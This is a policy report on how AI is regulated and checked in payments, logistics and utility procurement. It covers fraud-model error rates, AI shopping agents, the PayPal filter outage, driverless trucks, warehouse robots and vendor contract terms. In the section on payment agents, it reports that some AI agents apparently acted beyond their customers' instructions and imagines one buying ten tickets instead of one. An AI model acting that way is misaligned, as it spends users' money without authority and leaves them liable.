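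| Setting | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Fraud missed per day | Good payments stopped per day | Good payments stopped per fraud caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 90% | 0.5% | 200 | 49,990 | 28 |
| Medium | 75% | 0.1% | 500 | 9,998 | 7 |
| Lenient | 50% | 0.02% | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2 |

Human review can't easily solve this. If each check takes five minutes, reviewing every payment stopped under the strict setting would take about 540 people working eight-hour days, and the medium setting would take about 120. This is probably why firms let the model refuse most payments by itself and save their staff for the doubtful or large ones.

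Small changes in a fraud model's false-positive rate also matter when payment volumes are large. Euro-area consumers and businesses made 77.7 billion non-cash payments in the first half of 2025, 57% of them by card, according to the ECB's *Zahlungsverkehrsstatistik für das erste Halbjahr 2025* (2026). That is about 245 million card payments a day. If every issuer had a false-positive rate of 0.1%, together they would refuse about 245,000 good card payments a day. An update that raised the rate to 0.5% would add almost a million more. A test on a few thousand payments could easily miss the difference.

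### What the networks have published

The card networks publish large totals for the fraud they prevent, but not the figures needed for this calculation. Visa said in 2024 that it had prevented $40 billion of fraudulent activity in the year to September 2023. That total is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the stopped payments were actually fraudulent. Bank validators face the same problem.

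Mastercard announced a new version of its scoring tool in February 2024. It said initial modelling showed that the tool improved fraud detection by an average of 20%, and by up to 300% in some cases. A 20% improvement could mean that the detection rate rose from 50% to 60%, or from 75% to 90%. Mastercard also described the tool as using generative AI, so the footnote in SR 26-2 could be read to exclude it. But the tool produces a risk score like any other fraud model, so a bank might reasonably validate it as one.

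Visa also tested a model on past British bank transfers with Pay.UK, which runs the country's main retail payment systems. Visa reported in 2024 that the model had identified 54% of the frauds that had got past the banks' own systems. This figure is more informative because it has a clear baseline. But the test used historical data, and criminals change their methods once a new model starts blocking them.

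### Payments started by AI agents

Fraud models and payment law both assume that a person starts a payment, or at least agrees to it. An AI agent that shops or pays bills for a customer complicates that assumption, especially if the customer has given it their bank password.

Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026) reports that major US banks were blocking outside AI agents from customers' accounts in October 2026. Morgan Stanley had blocked them even though it hadn't seen one go rogue. The head of the brokerage Charles Schwab said it blocked agents too, but that there weren't many. Schwab and JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, had described keeping such agents out before Axios reported on 22 October that some agents seemed to have gone beyond their customers' instructions. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services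 That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately verify the Axios report.

A banking source told Dunya News that such payments can't count as unauthorised if the customer shared the password. For US debit cards and bank transfers, that is close to the official interpretation of Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers. If a customer gives someone access and that person exceeds their authority, the customer is liable until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. The interpretation was written with relatives and employees in mind, but a court would probably apply it to a company that runs an agent. A customer who asked for one plane ticket and got ten might then have to pursue the agent's developer, not the bank.

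EU law makes this kind of arrangement harder to set up. A company that starts payments from customers' accounts at other banks generally needs a licence and has to identify itself to the bank. For most online payments, the customer's approval also has to be tied to a specific amount and payee. An instruction such as "buy the ticket if it falls below €200" doesn't meet this requirement, because the customer doesn't yet know the price or perhaps the airline. The agent could ask for approval just before paying, which is safer but removes much of the convenience.

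Visa and Mastercard each announced arrangements for payments by AI agents in April 2025. The agent gets a token, a substitute for the card number, that the customer can limit to certain purchases. The bank can then see that an agent is involved, and the customer can cut it off. The token would also help the fraud model, which may otherwise treat an agent's speed and unfamiliar device as signs of theft. However, these are private rules, and an agent that logs in with a shared password avoids them.

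According to Morrison Foerster's summary of the OCC framework, a bank's resilience plan may address outside AI agents that use the bank's channels, as well as the bank's own agents.

### When PayPal's filter failed

In August 2025 a security system that PayPal used to screen direct debits stopped working. PayPal collects money from many German customers by debiting their bank accounts, and it normally removes suspicious debits before sending the rest to the banks. During the outage it sent the debits without screening them. KPMG's *Zahlungsdienstleister-Störung* (2026), which doesn't name PayPal but clearly describes the same incident, says the filters were off from Friday evening to Monday morning.

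German banks responded by blocking PayPal's debits, legitimate or not. The newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung put the total at more than €10 billion without naming its sources. Business Recorder's *German banks halted 10 billion euros in PayPal payments on fraud concerns* cites a banking source who told Reuters the total was somewhere between hundreds of millions and billions. KPMG also gives a figure above €10 billion, but for unchecked debits that reached the banks, which may differ from the amount they blocked. It adds that some individual debits were for several hundred million euros. Thirty debits of €350 million would exceed €10 billion, so the total is a poor guide to how many shoppers were affected.

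It is unclear whether the filter used machine learning. KPMG describes it as fraud detection and batch validation, including a module for spotting unauthorised or faulty debit mandates, which could be a learned model, fixed rules or both. KPMG attributes the failure to a technical fault and found no indication of human error in the validation process. Particle.news' *PayPal Glitch Fixed as German Banks Work Through Blocked Debits*, a news summary, reports that PayPal blamed an error in a system update. PayPal told Reuters only that there had been a temporary service interruption and that it had quickly identified the cause.

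The incident is useful evidence about AI either way, because the filter was missing rather than giving wrong answers, so validating the model would not have helped. DORA's duties on change control and continuity are much more relevant, and they apply to PayPal's European business, which is a bank in Luxembourg. But DORA leaves the firm to make the crucial choice of whether payments should stop or continue when the fraud check is unavailable. A simple limit on the size of a debit, running separately from the main filter, would have caught the most absurd debits.

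The banks' own systems were a weak backup. According to KPMG, they were set up to detect unusual behaviour by individual customers, not a loss of controls at one very large sender. Many ran in batches on working days, and nobody reviewed alerts at the weekend. KPMG says the full extent became visible only on Monday evening, although press reports say banks were halting payments that day. The banks' only quick remedy was to refuse everything, so they declined a huge number of legitimate payments.

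Shops bore part of the cost. PayPal accounts for almost 30% of German online sales, according to a retail institute cited in heise online's *Paypal payment blocks have a lasting effect*. The retailer Otto suspended PayPal payments, and the savings banks' processor checked individual debits by hand to avoid charging people twice. PayPal promised to refund all legitimate merchant transactions, but a trade association said retailers would not automatically get their money back.

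Germany's regulator was in contact with the banks, but Luxembourg's was responsible for PayPal. It told heise online that there had been no major disruption requiring it to intervene, but the savings banks' association reported a significant impact on payments throughout Europe, particularly in Germany.

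## Logistics: vehicle, machinery, port and transport rules

Logistics has no equivalent of the financial regulators that oversee banks and payment firms, so the rules for its AI change each time the goods move from one kind of machine to another. Suppose a container of bicycles arrives by sea, passes through a port and a warehouse, and goes by truck to another city, where vans deliver the bicycles to customers.

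| Step | What the AI may do | Main rules in the EU | Main rules in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship | Steer and avoid collisions | International safety conventions, plus a voluntary code for autonomous ships | The same |
| Port | Run cranes and driverless container carriers | Machinery law and workplace safety law | Workplace safety rules for marine terminals |
| Warehouse | Direct robots and stop them near people | Machinery law and workplace safety law | General workplace safety law, with no standard for robots |
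| Truck | Drive | Vehicle approval and national road law | Federal vehicle standards and state law |
| Delivery route | Assign stops, loads and shifts | Employment, data protection and driving-hours law | Driving-hours rules and, in some states, laws on warehouse quotas |

The AI Act could apply to most of these machines, but it leaves nearly all of the actual requirements to other laws.

### The AI Act's product route

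The Act's critical-infrastructure entry doesn't cover companies that move freight, so the AI in a ship, crane or truck has to qualify as high-risk through Article 6(1), which covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. The AI must be the product itself or a safety component of it, and the product must require a third-party conformity assessment, in which an independent body checks it before sale.

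The European Commission interprets the second condition broadly in its draft guidelines. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip outside assessment if it follows official technical standards in full. The Commission counts those products too, because it doesn't think a manufacturer's choice of assessment procedure should decide whether its AI is high-risk. This reading is slightly awkward because the law refers to products "required" to have an outside assessment, but EU legislators used the same logic in a recital to their 2025 toy safety law. This route to high-risk status also covers AI that arrives as an update, an add-on or a remote service, so a robot could acquire a high-risk system years after the warehouse bought it.

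The effect of high-risk status depends on which section of Annex I lists the product's safety law. Section A includes lifts, pressure equipment and radio equipment. High-risk AI in these products must meet the AI Act's requirements directly from August 2028. Section B includes motor vehicles, marine equipment, railways and civil aviation. AI in these products can also be high-risk, but the Act's main duties don't apply to it. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's technical requirements "into account" when it next writes certain rules under the sector's own law.

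This instruction is weak because it has no deadline and lets the Commission decide how much of the AI Act to carry over. The draft guidelines use lane assistance in vehicles as an example of a safety component, because a sudden swerve could cause a crash. If the Commission had not yet revised the vehicle rules in 2029, a truck maker could sell such a system with no duties under the AI Act, such as those on training data. The truck would still need approval under the vehicle rules, which were strict about steering and braking long before the AI Act existed.

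### How machinery changed lists

Container cranes and warehouse robots are machinery, which *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* moved from Section A to Section B in July 2026. The same amendment postponed the high-risk duties. The stated reason for the move was to spare manufacturers overlapping requirements under the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, a briefing from EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks, concludes that manufacturers should in principle not need a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act.

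The arrangement for machinery is firmer than the one for trucks or trains. The European Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028 and give a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. They must reflect the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as risk management and human oversight, and its duties on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. Until standards for AI in machinery are available, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act.

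Providers have all the duties on that list, and deployers share only the duty to keep logs. The list omits Article 26, which requires a company using a high-risk system to follow the instructions, monitor its performance and assign competent people to oversee it. A warehouse operator would have had those duties for a robot's AI if machinery had stayed in Section A. EU workplace safety law still requires employers to provide suitable equipment and train people to use it, which overlaps with much of Article 26 but doesn't mention AI.

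The amendment also has no obvious fallback if the Commission is late. The robot's AI would then be classified as high-risk, but only the Machinery Regulation's existing rules would apply to it. Since late standards were one reason for postponing the AI Act's duties, another delay wouldn't be surprising.

As a result, the AI Act won't apply in full to a warehouse robot, even if it applies in full to AI in the lift the robot rides. For example, a lift that carries both people and goods may use AI to time its doors and detect obstacles. The Act will apply in full to that AI because the European Commission treats it as a safety component and lifts remain in Section A.

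### Self-learning safety functions from January 2027

The Machinery Regulation has its own rules on machine learning. It applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive, according to a Northern Ireland Assembly paper. The regulation also applies in Northern Ireland, while Great Britain keeps its own 2008 regulations, which are based on the old directive.

The regulation requires an independent assessment for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform a safety function. If a manufacturer builds such a system into a machine, the independent body assesses only that system. A camera that uses machine learning to detect people and stop a robot arm could fall into this category. A navigation model that finds the quickest route between shelves would not, provided something else prevents collisions.

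For machines that evolve or operate with some autonomy, the regulation also requires that:

- the manufacturer's risk assessment covers hazards that could arise as the behaviour evolves in foreseeable ways
- the control system keeps the machine within its defined task and movement space
- the machine can record data on safety-related decisions made by its software, with the data kept for a year
- it is possible to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe.

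Separate rules for autonomous mobile machines require either a protected zone or sensors that detect people and obstacles. A supervisor must also be able to stop the machine remotely.

It is unclear whether "self-evolving" covers the most common kind of product. Manufacturers usually train a vision model at the factory and then freeze it, so it doesn't learn in the warehouse. One could argue that its behaviour evolved during training, or that it no longer evolves. On the second reading, a manufacturer might avoid the compulsory assessment by freezing the model, even if it is bad at recognising a crouching person. Devices that detect people are on another of the regulation's lists, so the manufacturer would still have to follow official standards in full or go to an independent body. But a standard written for laser scanners won't necessarily test for the mistakes a neural network makes.

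The rules that apply therefore depend on the date of purchase. A robot sold in December 2026 has to meet the 2006 directive, which has no specific rules on machine learning. One sold in March 2027 has to meet the new regulation, and one sold in September 2028 should also have to meet the added AI requirements.

### Ships

The container's voyage comes under the safety conventions of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping. Its member states adopted a code for autonomous ships in May 2026. According to the IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human* (2026), the code took effect on 1 July but is not mandatory. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) says the code covers cargo ships of at least 500 gross tonnage whose key functions are operated autonomously or remotely.

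The code sets goals instead of prescribing equipment. It covers navigation, connectivity, remote operation, fire safety, and search and rescue, and emphasises risk assessment and cybersecurity. The master keeps overall responsibility for the ship even when not on board. NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, which analyses a late draft, notes that the code can apply to a ship that still has a crew.

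The IMO plans to use the voluntary period to gather experience. It expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030, which would come into force in January 2032. Until then, the country where a ship is registered can decide whether to use the code, but the older conventions still bind ships, and they assume a crew. For instance, the collision regulations require a proper lookout "by sight and hearing", and lawyers can argue about whether cameras and microphones count.

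Autonomous steering is still unusual. A shipping company is more likely to buy software that recommends a speed or route to save fuel. This probably wouldn't make the ship autonomous under the code, because the officers still choose the speed and route. They are responsible for the ship's safety whatever the software recommends, but no international rule requires anyone to test the software's advice.

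### The port

Ports used automated machinery long before modern AI. A terminal in Rotterdam began moving containers with driverless vehicles in 1993, and in 2024 the GAO found some automation at all ten of the largest American container ports. Automated terminals can run for decades, but many of the older vehicles follow fixed routes in areas closed to people. Their record is therefore poor evidence that a learned system can safely share a yard with human drivers.

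In the EU, a crane maker can normally assess an ordinary container crane itself. It would need an independent body to assess the crane if it had a self-learning safety function, such as a model that stops the load when someone walks underneath. Software that decides where to stack each container has no such function. If it stacks them badly, ships leave late, but the delay gives safety regulators no reason to investigate.

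The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires cranes at marine terminals to be regularly examined and certified. This mainly covers their structure, brakes and lifting capacity, so an inspector could certify a crane without examining the AI model that helps to steer it.

Dockworkers' contracts can restrict automation more than the law does. The agreement ratified in 2025 for container ports on the US East and Gulf coasts prohibits fully automated terminals. The ban protects jobs and also keeps people in a position to notice when a machine goes wrong.

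### The warehouse

OSHA has no specific standard for robots. An inspector can use general rules, such as those on guarding dangerous machine parts and cutting the power before repairs. If none fits, the inspector can turn to the general duty clause, which requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm. OSHA then has to show that the industry or the employer recognised the hazard and that it could feasibly have been reduced. This is easier to show for the risk of a robot crushing a worker than for a vision model error that nobody had seen before.

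Voluntary industry standards are useful evidence of which hazards an industry recognises. Some older rules fit autonomous machines badly. For example, OSHA's forklift standard has long provisions on training and evaluating operators, but a self-driving forklift has no operator.

Amazon is the best-documented case. It announced its millionth warehouse robot in July 2025, and it needed no federal approval of the robots' software before using them. The public has injury data instead. *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, a study by Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran, compared Amazon's robotic and conventional warehouses and found about 40% fewer severe injuries at the robotic sites but about 77% more minor ones.

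A plausible explanation is that robots spare workers some walking and heavy handling, but leave them repeating the same movements at a faster pace. If so, the robots could pass every collision test while more people in the warehouse were injured. The study can't separate the effects of the robots from those of the work targets introduced with them, and it provides little evidence about how often the robots' AI makes mistakes.

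OSHA can act on this kind of injury. In December 2024, Amazon settled federal cases about ergonomic hazards at ten sites. It paid $145,000 and agreed to measures across its US warehouses. But OSHA brought those cases after people had worked in these conditions for years, and the cases concerned lifting, twisting and long hours rather than software.

### Driverless trucks: federal rules

American truck makers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. No federal agency has to approve the driving software before a driverless truck goes on the road, although the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can order a recall if it finds a safety defect. A truck that keeps its steering wheel, pedals and mirrors can meet the standards the same way a conventional truck does.

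The federal government plans to change this framework, mostly to accommodate driverless vehicles. Overdrive's *DOT clearing way for driverless trucks with wiper, mirror, steering exemptions* lists proposals on windscreen wipers, gear shifting and brakes. In *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), NHTSA has also asked for comments on interim guidance about exemptions for deploying automated vehicles commercially.

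In September 2026 the Transportation Department published a national strategy. Lockridge (2026) reports in *What DOT’s AV Strategy Means for Trucking* that it includes plans for driverless-truck regulations and freight corridors that cross state lines. The strategy creates no binding obligations, as Fischer (2026) points out in *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles*.

Federal trucking regulators have publicly spent the most time on what a driverless truck should do about warning triangles. When a truck stops on a highway, the driver has to put out three reflective triangles or a set of flares, as the Federal Register (2024) explains. A truck with nobody on board can't do this. In 2023 Waymo and Aurora, two developers of driverless systems, asked for permission to use flashing beacons on the cab instead. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking companies,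 refused because the two developers had given too little detail and data to show that the beacons were as safe, according to FreightWaves' *Regulators deny roadside warning exemption for autonomous trucks*.

Aurora then obtained a waiver for three months at a time. One letter covered January to April (FMCSA, 2026), and another extended the waiver to July (FMCSA, 2026). Aurora also applied for a five-year exemption (FMCSA, *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation*, 2026). The agency granted one in October for all qualifying autonomous trucks. An association of independent truckers questioned the beacons' safety, according to *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles* (Garner-Bunch, 2026).

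Warning triangles matter because drivers sometimes hit stopped trucks at high speed. But federal regulators required the beacons to pass a comparison with the equipment they replaced without requiring the same of the software that replaced the driver.

### Driverless trucks: Texas and California

Most early driverless freight operates in Texas. Since 28 May 2026, the state has required companies to hold an authorisation to operate commercial vehicles that carry goods or passengers without a human driver (Texas Department of Motor Vehicles press release, *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements*, 2026).

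The application consists largely of written statements. Under Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*, the company or manufacturer acknowledges that each vehicle:

- can obey traffic law
- has a recording device
- complies with federal law, including the vehicle safety standards
- can bring itself to a safe stop if the driving system fails
- is registered and insured.

The company also has to give the state police a plan for how firefighters and other emergency workers should deal with the vehicle. If the application is complete, the department "shall approve" it. The law doesn't require the company to submit test results, a collision rate or an engineer's assessment. According to TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, there is no fee and the authorisation doesn't expire.

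Under Texas law, the department can suspend an authorisation immediately if the company fails to update its documents, but the process is slower if a truck is dangerous. The department can then act only if the truck's operation has caused serious bodily injury or is likely to. It must first send the company a notice and give it a reasonable time to fix the problem, and a suspension has to wait for a final decision. In the meantime, police can still enforce traffic law on the road, and they issue any ticket to the company that holds the authorisation.

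A state could justify such a light system because its motor vehicle department probably doesn't have the staff to judge driving software, and a superficial review could give the public false confidence. The statements also give the state something to hold a company to. But a company can make every statement in good faith and still be wrong about its own truck, and an outside check would be most useful in that case.

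California is more cautious. It did not permit testing of heavy driverless trucks on its roads until August 2026, with Aurora and Kodiak among the first companies approved. *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that the Teamsters union is suing the state over the new regulations. A company must test with a safety driver, and then without one, before it can apply to deploy. A truck that needs no further permission in Texas could therefore be several stages away from carrying the same load in California.

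### Aurora's record in Texas

Aurora began carrying freight without a driver between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025, a year before Texas started to enforce its authorisation requirement. Its most visible early restriction came from the manufacturer of its trucks, which asked Aurora within weeks to put a person back in the driver's seat. Aurora agreed, although it said the observer would not drive, so many of its early "driverless" miles had someone on board.

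The service has grown quickly. In late 2025, Land Line, a truckers' magazine, reported five trucks in regular service and just over 100,000 driverless miles. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) puts the total at 440,000 miles by June 2026 and describes an agreement with a freight carrier for 500 trucks. Holland & Knight (2026) reports that Aurora had ten routes by July and planned to have about 200 driverless trucks by year-end. Aurora also has competitors. Texas DPS's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists emergency plans from 16 companies, including several that make trucks' driving systems, and FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026) reports that Volvo and its partners have started a service in Texas.

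The main safety figure comes from Aurora itself, which reported more than 250,000 driverless miles as of January 2026 with no collisions attributed to its system (Electric Cars Report, 2026). The collision count excludes any collisions that Aurora blames on someone else.

The distance is also too short to show much. If something hasn't happened in *n* miles, a standard rule of thumb gives an upper limit of about 3/*n* for its rate, with 95% confidence. For 250,000 miles, that limit is one collision every 83,000 miles. American large trucks have a police-reported crash roughly every 600,000 miles, whoever is at fault. Aurora's record is therefore consistent with a system much safer than a human driver or several times worse.

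Fatal crashes are harder still. Large trucks are involved in about 1.5 of them for every 100 million miles. To show with the same confidence that its trucks were no worse, Aurora would have to drive about 200 million miles without one:

3 ÷ (1.5 ÷ 100,000,000) = 200,000,000

If 200 trucks each drove 150,000 miles a year, that would take nearly seven years, and Aurora would probably change the software many times before then. Regulators can't reasonably wait for this evidence before allowing any trucks on the road, so they have to judge the system by other evidence, such as simulations, near misses and a structured argument for why it is safe. Aurora has voluntarily published some such evidence, but Texas doesn't require it.

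Bad weather stopped or limited Aurora's driverless operations about 40% of the time in 2025, so the early miles came disproportionately from good conditions. Electric Cars Report describes newer software that can handle more rain, fog and wind, but the earlier miles are little evidence of how safely the trucks drive in a storm. According to Land Line, the independent truckers' association complained that mostly voluntary federal reporting leaves the public "in the dark" about how safe and reliable these systems are.

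### Driverless trucks in Europe and Britain

A driverless truck needs much more approval in the EU. A 2022 regulation sets rules for approving fully automated vehicles, including trucks that travel between fixed hubs. The manufacturer must document its safety case and show that it has a safety management system, and the approval authority audits this and tests the vehicle. Even after approval, each country decides where and how driverless vehicles can operate. Germany, for example, requires an approved operating area and a human technical supervisor, who can work remotely.

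The vehicle rules, unlike those in Texas, already require evidence about the driving system as a whole, so the AI Act's weak treatment of vehicles may matter less than it seems.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, makes a company answerable for how each vehicle drives, and provides for licensed operators when nobody in the vehicle could take over. The government has aimed to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027. An earlier permit scheme covers passenger services such as taxis and buses, so hauliers can't use it.

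### Software that plans routes and work

Several regulators oversee self-driving trucks, but safety regulators usually don't oversee software that routes human drivers or decides how much stock to hold, because it isn't a vehicle, a machine or a part of either. If stock software sends 400 bicycles to the wrong city, the shop has to seek a remedy under its contracts. For international road freight in Europe, a treaty generally limits compensation for late delivery to the price of the transport, which may be far less than the shop lost in sales.

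More rules can apply when the software manages people. Some systems that assign tasks or monitor performance will be high-risk under the AI Act's employment entry from December 2027. A tool that puts stops in the shortest order, without using any information about the individual driver, should fall outside that entry. Data protection law can apply sooner, since a route plan with a driver's name on it is personal data. In 2024 Italy's data protection authority fined Foodinho, a food delivery company owned by Glovo, €5 million over its handling of couriers' data, including automated systems that scored couriers and assigned their work.

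EU countries also had until 2 December 2026 to implement a directive on platform work. It requires delivery platforms to have people oversee their automated management systems, and to assess whether those systems endanger workers' safety or put undue pressure on them. The directive covers couriers who work through a platform, but not ordinary employees of a parcel company, even if the software managing them puts them under just as much pressure.

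Driving-hours law comes closest to regulating the plan the software produces. In the EU, a truck driver must take a 45-minute break after four and a half hours of driving, and the haulier has to organise work so that drivers can comply. If the software schedules five hours of driving without a break, the haulier is responsible. Delivery vans are often too light for these rules to apply in full. California and several other US states prohibit large warehouse employers from setting quotas that prevent workers from taking breaks, and require them to disclose their quotas. These laws apply whether a manager or an AI model sets the quota.

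These laws all protect workers or customers from particular results, but none requires the company to check that the plan would still work in a flood or a port closure, when a model trained on normal weeks is most likely to be wrong.

### Which logistics firms NIS2 covers

NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, covers parts of the bicycles' journey and leaves gaps between them. Assuming that each firm is at least medium-sized:

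| Covered | Generally not covered |
|---|---|
| Shipping companies, port managers and firms that operate equipment within ports | Individual ships, as distinct from the companies that run them |
| Airlines, airports, railway companies and rail infrastructure managers | Ordinary road hauliers |
| Road authorities that control traffic, and operators of intelligent transport systems | General warehouse operators |
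| Postal and courier companies | Transport that isn't combined with another step in postal delivery |
| Manufacturers of machinery and motor vehicles | Most companies that only sell route-planning software |

Ordinary haulage and warehousing therefore fall outside the directive, but a firm may be covered because of something else it does. NIS2 includes wholesale food distribution and the distribution of chemicals, so a food wholesaler's warehouse can be covered when an identical one storing bicycles is not. A haulier can also be covered if a member state has identified it as a critical entity, and national laws can go further than the directive. Covered customers must manage their suppliers' security, so some hauliers will find similar requirements in their contracts.

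Whether NIS2 covers a company has little to do with how much the company depends on AI. A courier firm with 60 employees and a simple routing tool has to manage its cyber risks and report significant incidents. A haulier that dispatches all 2,000 of its trucks with one cloud-based model may have neither duty under NIS2, although an attack on that model could stop far more deliveries.

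## What buyers can demand through procurement and contracts

A haulier not covered by NIS2 can still use its contract to require the supplier of its dispatch model to report cyberattacks. Grid standards don't specify how accurate a load forecast must be, but a grid company can do so in its contract. Purchasing law allows such terms but seldom requires them, because legislators wrote it mainly to stop public bodies and monopolies from overpaying or favouring particular suppliers.

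### What purchasing law regulates

In the EU, the Utilities Directive (2014/25/EU) sets tendering rules for energy, water, transport and postal services. It applies to public authorities, companies they control, and private companies with special or exclusive rights, such as a monopoly on running local power lines. For supplies and services, the rules apply to contracts worth about €430,000 or more. The European Commission can exempt activities that are open to competition, and has done so for electricity generation in several countries. Payment firms, road hauliers and private warehouse operators can generally buy however they like.

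A covered buyer has to treat bidders equally and choose the most economically advantageous tender, which can mean the lowest price or the best mix of price and quality. In its technical specification, the buyer can describe the performance it needs or refer to a standard, but it must accept equivalent solutions and usually can't name a brand. It may also ask bidders for a test report from an independent body.

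These procurement rules don't require the buyer to check whether the AI works. A company could lawfully buy an outage-detection tool through a tender that awards no marks for accuracy. The law does push careful buyers towards measurable requirements, because losing bidders can challenge vague ones. A requirement for "trustworthy AI" would invite a lawsuit, but every bidder can understand "detects at least 90% of the outages in this set of past storms", and the company can check it.

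The directive also restricts changes to a signed contract. If a change makes the contract materially different, the company normally has to hold a new tender, unless the original contract clearly provided for the change. An update that turns a warning tool into one that switches power lines could well be material. But if the update is free, the purchasing department gets no invoice to alert it, and rival vendors who might complain will probably never hear about the change.

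Britain's Procurement Act 2023 requires public authorities to publish at least three performance indicators for most contracts above £5 million. For an AI tool, these could include its error rate. Private utilities are exempt from this requirement. In the United States, no general tendering law applies when a private utility buys software.

### Writing the AI Act into a tender

Critical entities can demand compliance with the AI Act in their tenders without revealing their status. In paragraph 191 of its draft guidelines, the European Commission notes that other companies may demand the same for reasons of cybersecurity, governance or liability. This protects critical entities only if ordinary companies do make the demand. In a small country where only critical entities did so, the tender would reveal their status.

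If a tender asks for "compliance with the AI Act", the vendor of a load-forecasting tool can truthfully answer that its product complies, since on the Commission's reading the high-risk duties don't apply to it. A buyer that wants the high-risk requirements met should ask for that explicitly, whatever the tool's legal classification. The buyer and vendor would also have to agree on what counts as proof, because most of the technical standards are still missing.

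### Contract terms that DORA requires

Financial firms in the EU have less freedom over their contracts because DORA prescribes terms for technology services. The list of terms is longer when the service supports a critical or important function, as fraud scoring usually does. The contract must then include precise performance targets, contingency plans, rights of access and audit, and a transition period in case the firm leaves. The supplier must also report developments that could materially affect its service.

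DORA requires performance targets but lets the parties decide what to measure. A bank buying a fraud model could set a maximum false-positive rate. It could also settle for 99.9% availability, which the model could easily meet while refusing thousands of good customers.

### What CIP-013 makes American utilities ask

The nearest American equivalent for the grid is CIP-013, the NERC standard on cybersecurity risk from suppliers. It applies to high- and medium-impact systems, so it would cover the transmission operator's switching tool but not a model at a small solar farm. As set out in NERC's *Cyber Security* (2024), a utility must have a plan for assessing the risks of what it buys, and the plan must include a way of addressing six matters with vendors:

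- notice of security incidents involving the vendor's products
- coordination of the response to those incidents
- notice when a vendor's employee should no longer have access
- disclosure of known vulnerabilities
- checks that software and patches are genuine and unaltered
- controls on remote access by the vendor.

The list does not cover model changes, training data or model failure. The fifth item comes closest, since it would show that a new model file came from the vendor and that nobody tampered with it in transit, but a badly retrained model would pass that check. Similarly, a vendor might have to disclose that an attacker could poison its training data, if it knew of such a weakness, but not that the model performs poorly in ice storms.

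The utility doesn't have to obtain what it asks for. In a note to the standard, NERC excludes the actual terms of the contract, and the vendor's adherence to them, from the requirement to carry out the plan. So a utility that requests incident notices and is refused can probably still comply if it followed its own process.

A utility can ask for more than the six items. The *Supply Chain Cyber Security Risk Management Plan* (2024) from LADWP, Los Angeles's municipal utility, has a vendor questionnaire attached. A utility could add a page on AI to a questionnaire like that with very little work.

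Checking vendors' answers is harder. FERC (2025) had proposed requiring utilities to verify the information vendors give them, but dropped the requirement after objections about cost, how auditors would judge compliance, and utilities' "lack of leverage" over vendors. It instead encouraged utilities to verify the information voluntarily. Nobody in the proceeding disputed that relying on unverified information is a security risk.

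FERC did order NERC to strengthen CIP-013 in other ways. *2025-06 Project Update* (Johnson, 2026), a NERC presentation, describes a draft under which a utility would have to reassess a product before installing it if the last assessment was more than 24 months old (for high-impact systems) or 36 months old (for medium-impact systems). The utility would also have to reassess risks periodically after installation. This duty would apply to products bought before CIP-013 existed, according to NERC's *Project 2025-06 FAQ Document* (2026).

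The draft also extends the standard to other devices inside the protected network, which could include the server that runs a day-ahead forecast. That would close a gap, but the assessment would still be about security. NERC has until May 2027 to finish, and the new version would take effect at least 18 months after approval, so these duties probably won't apply before 2029.

### Federal buyers

Two April 2025 memoranda from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) require federal agencies, including government corporations, to ask for much more. The memoranda should therefore apply to the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government corporation that generates electricity, and to the Bonneville Power Administration, part of the Department of Energy, although OMB names neither. They don't bind private utilities.

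The first memorandum, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025), sets extra requirements for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on safety, critical infrastructure or people's rights. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions in safety-critical functions of infrastructure, in traffic control, or in moving robots, vehicles and industrial equipment that could seriously injure someone. Human oversight of the decision doesn't change the classification.

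A switching tool at Bonneville would almost certainly be high-impact. A demand forecast might be too, if staff rely mainly on it to schedule power stations, because OMB's definition doesn't require the AI to have a safety function. The European Commission's draft puts the same kind of forecast outside the high-risk category.

For high-impact AI, an agency must run tests before deployment and write an impact assessment, and someone who wasn't involved in the development must review the assessment. The agency must then monitor the system, train the operators and, where practicable, provide a fail-safe. If it can't meet these requirements, it has to stop using the AI. Its chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", which is easy to argue when the operation is supplying electricity. But the officer must report the waiver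 to OMB within 30 days, and the agency generally has to publish a summary of its reasons.

The second memorandum, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, 2025), covers purchases and is a more useful model for other buyers. It applies to solicitations issued since the end of September 2025, and to older contracts extended since then. The contract must let the agency evaluate the AI regularly, for example every quarter. For its own independent evaluations, the agency must use data that resembles real operating data and that the vendor can't access. A test like this would catch a forecast that had slowly lost accuracy, which CIP-013 would miss.

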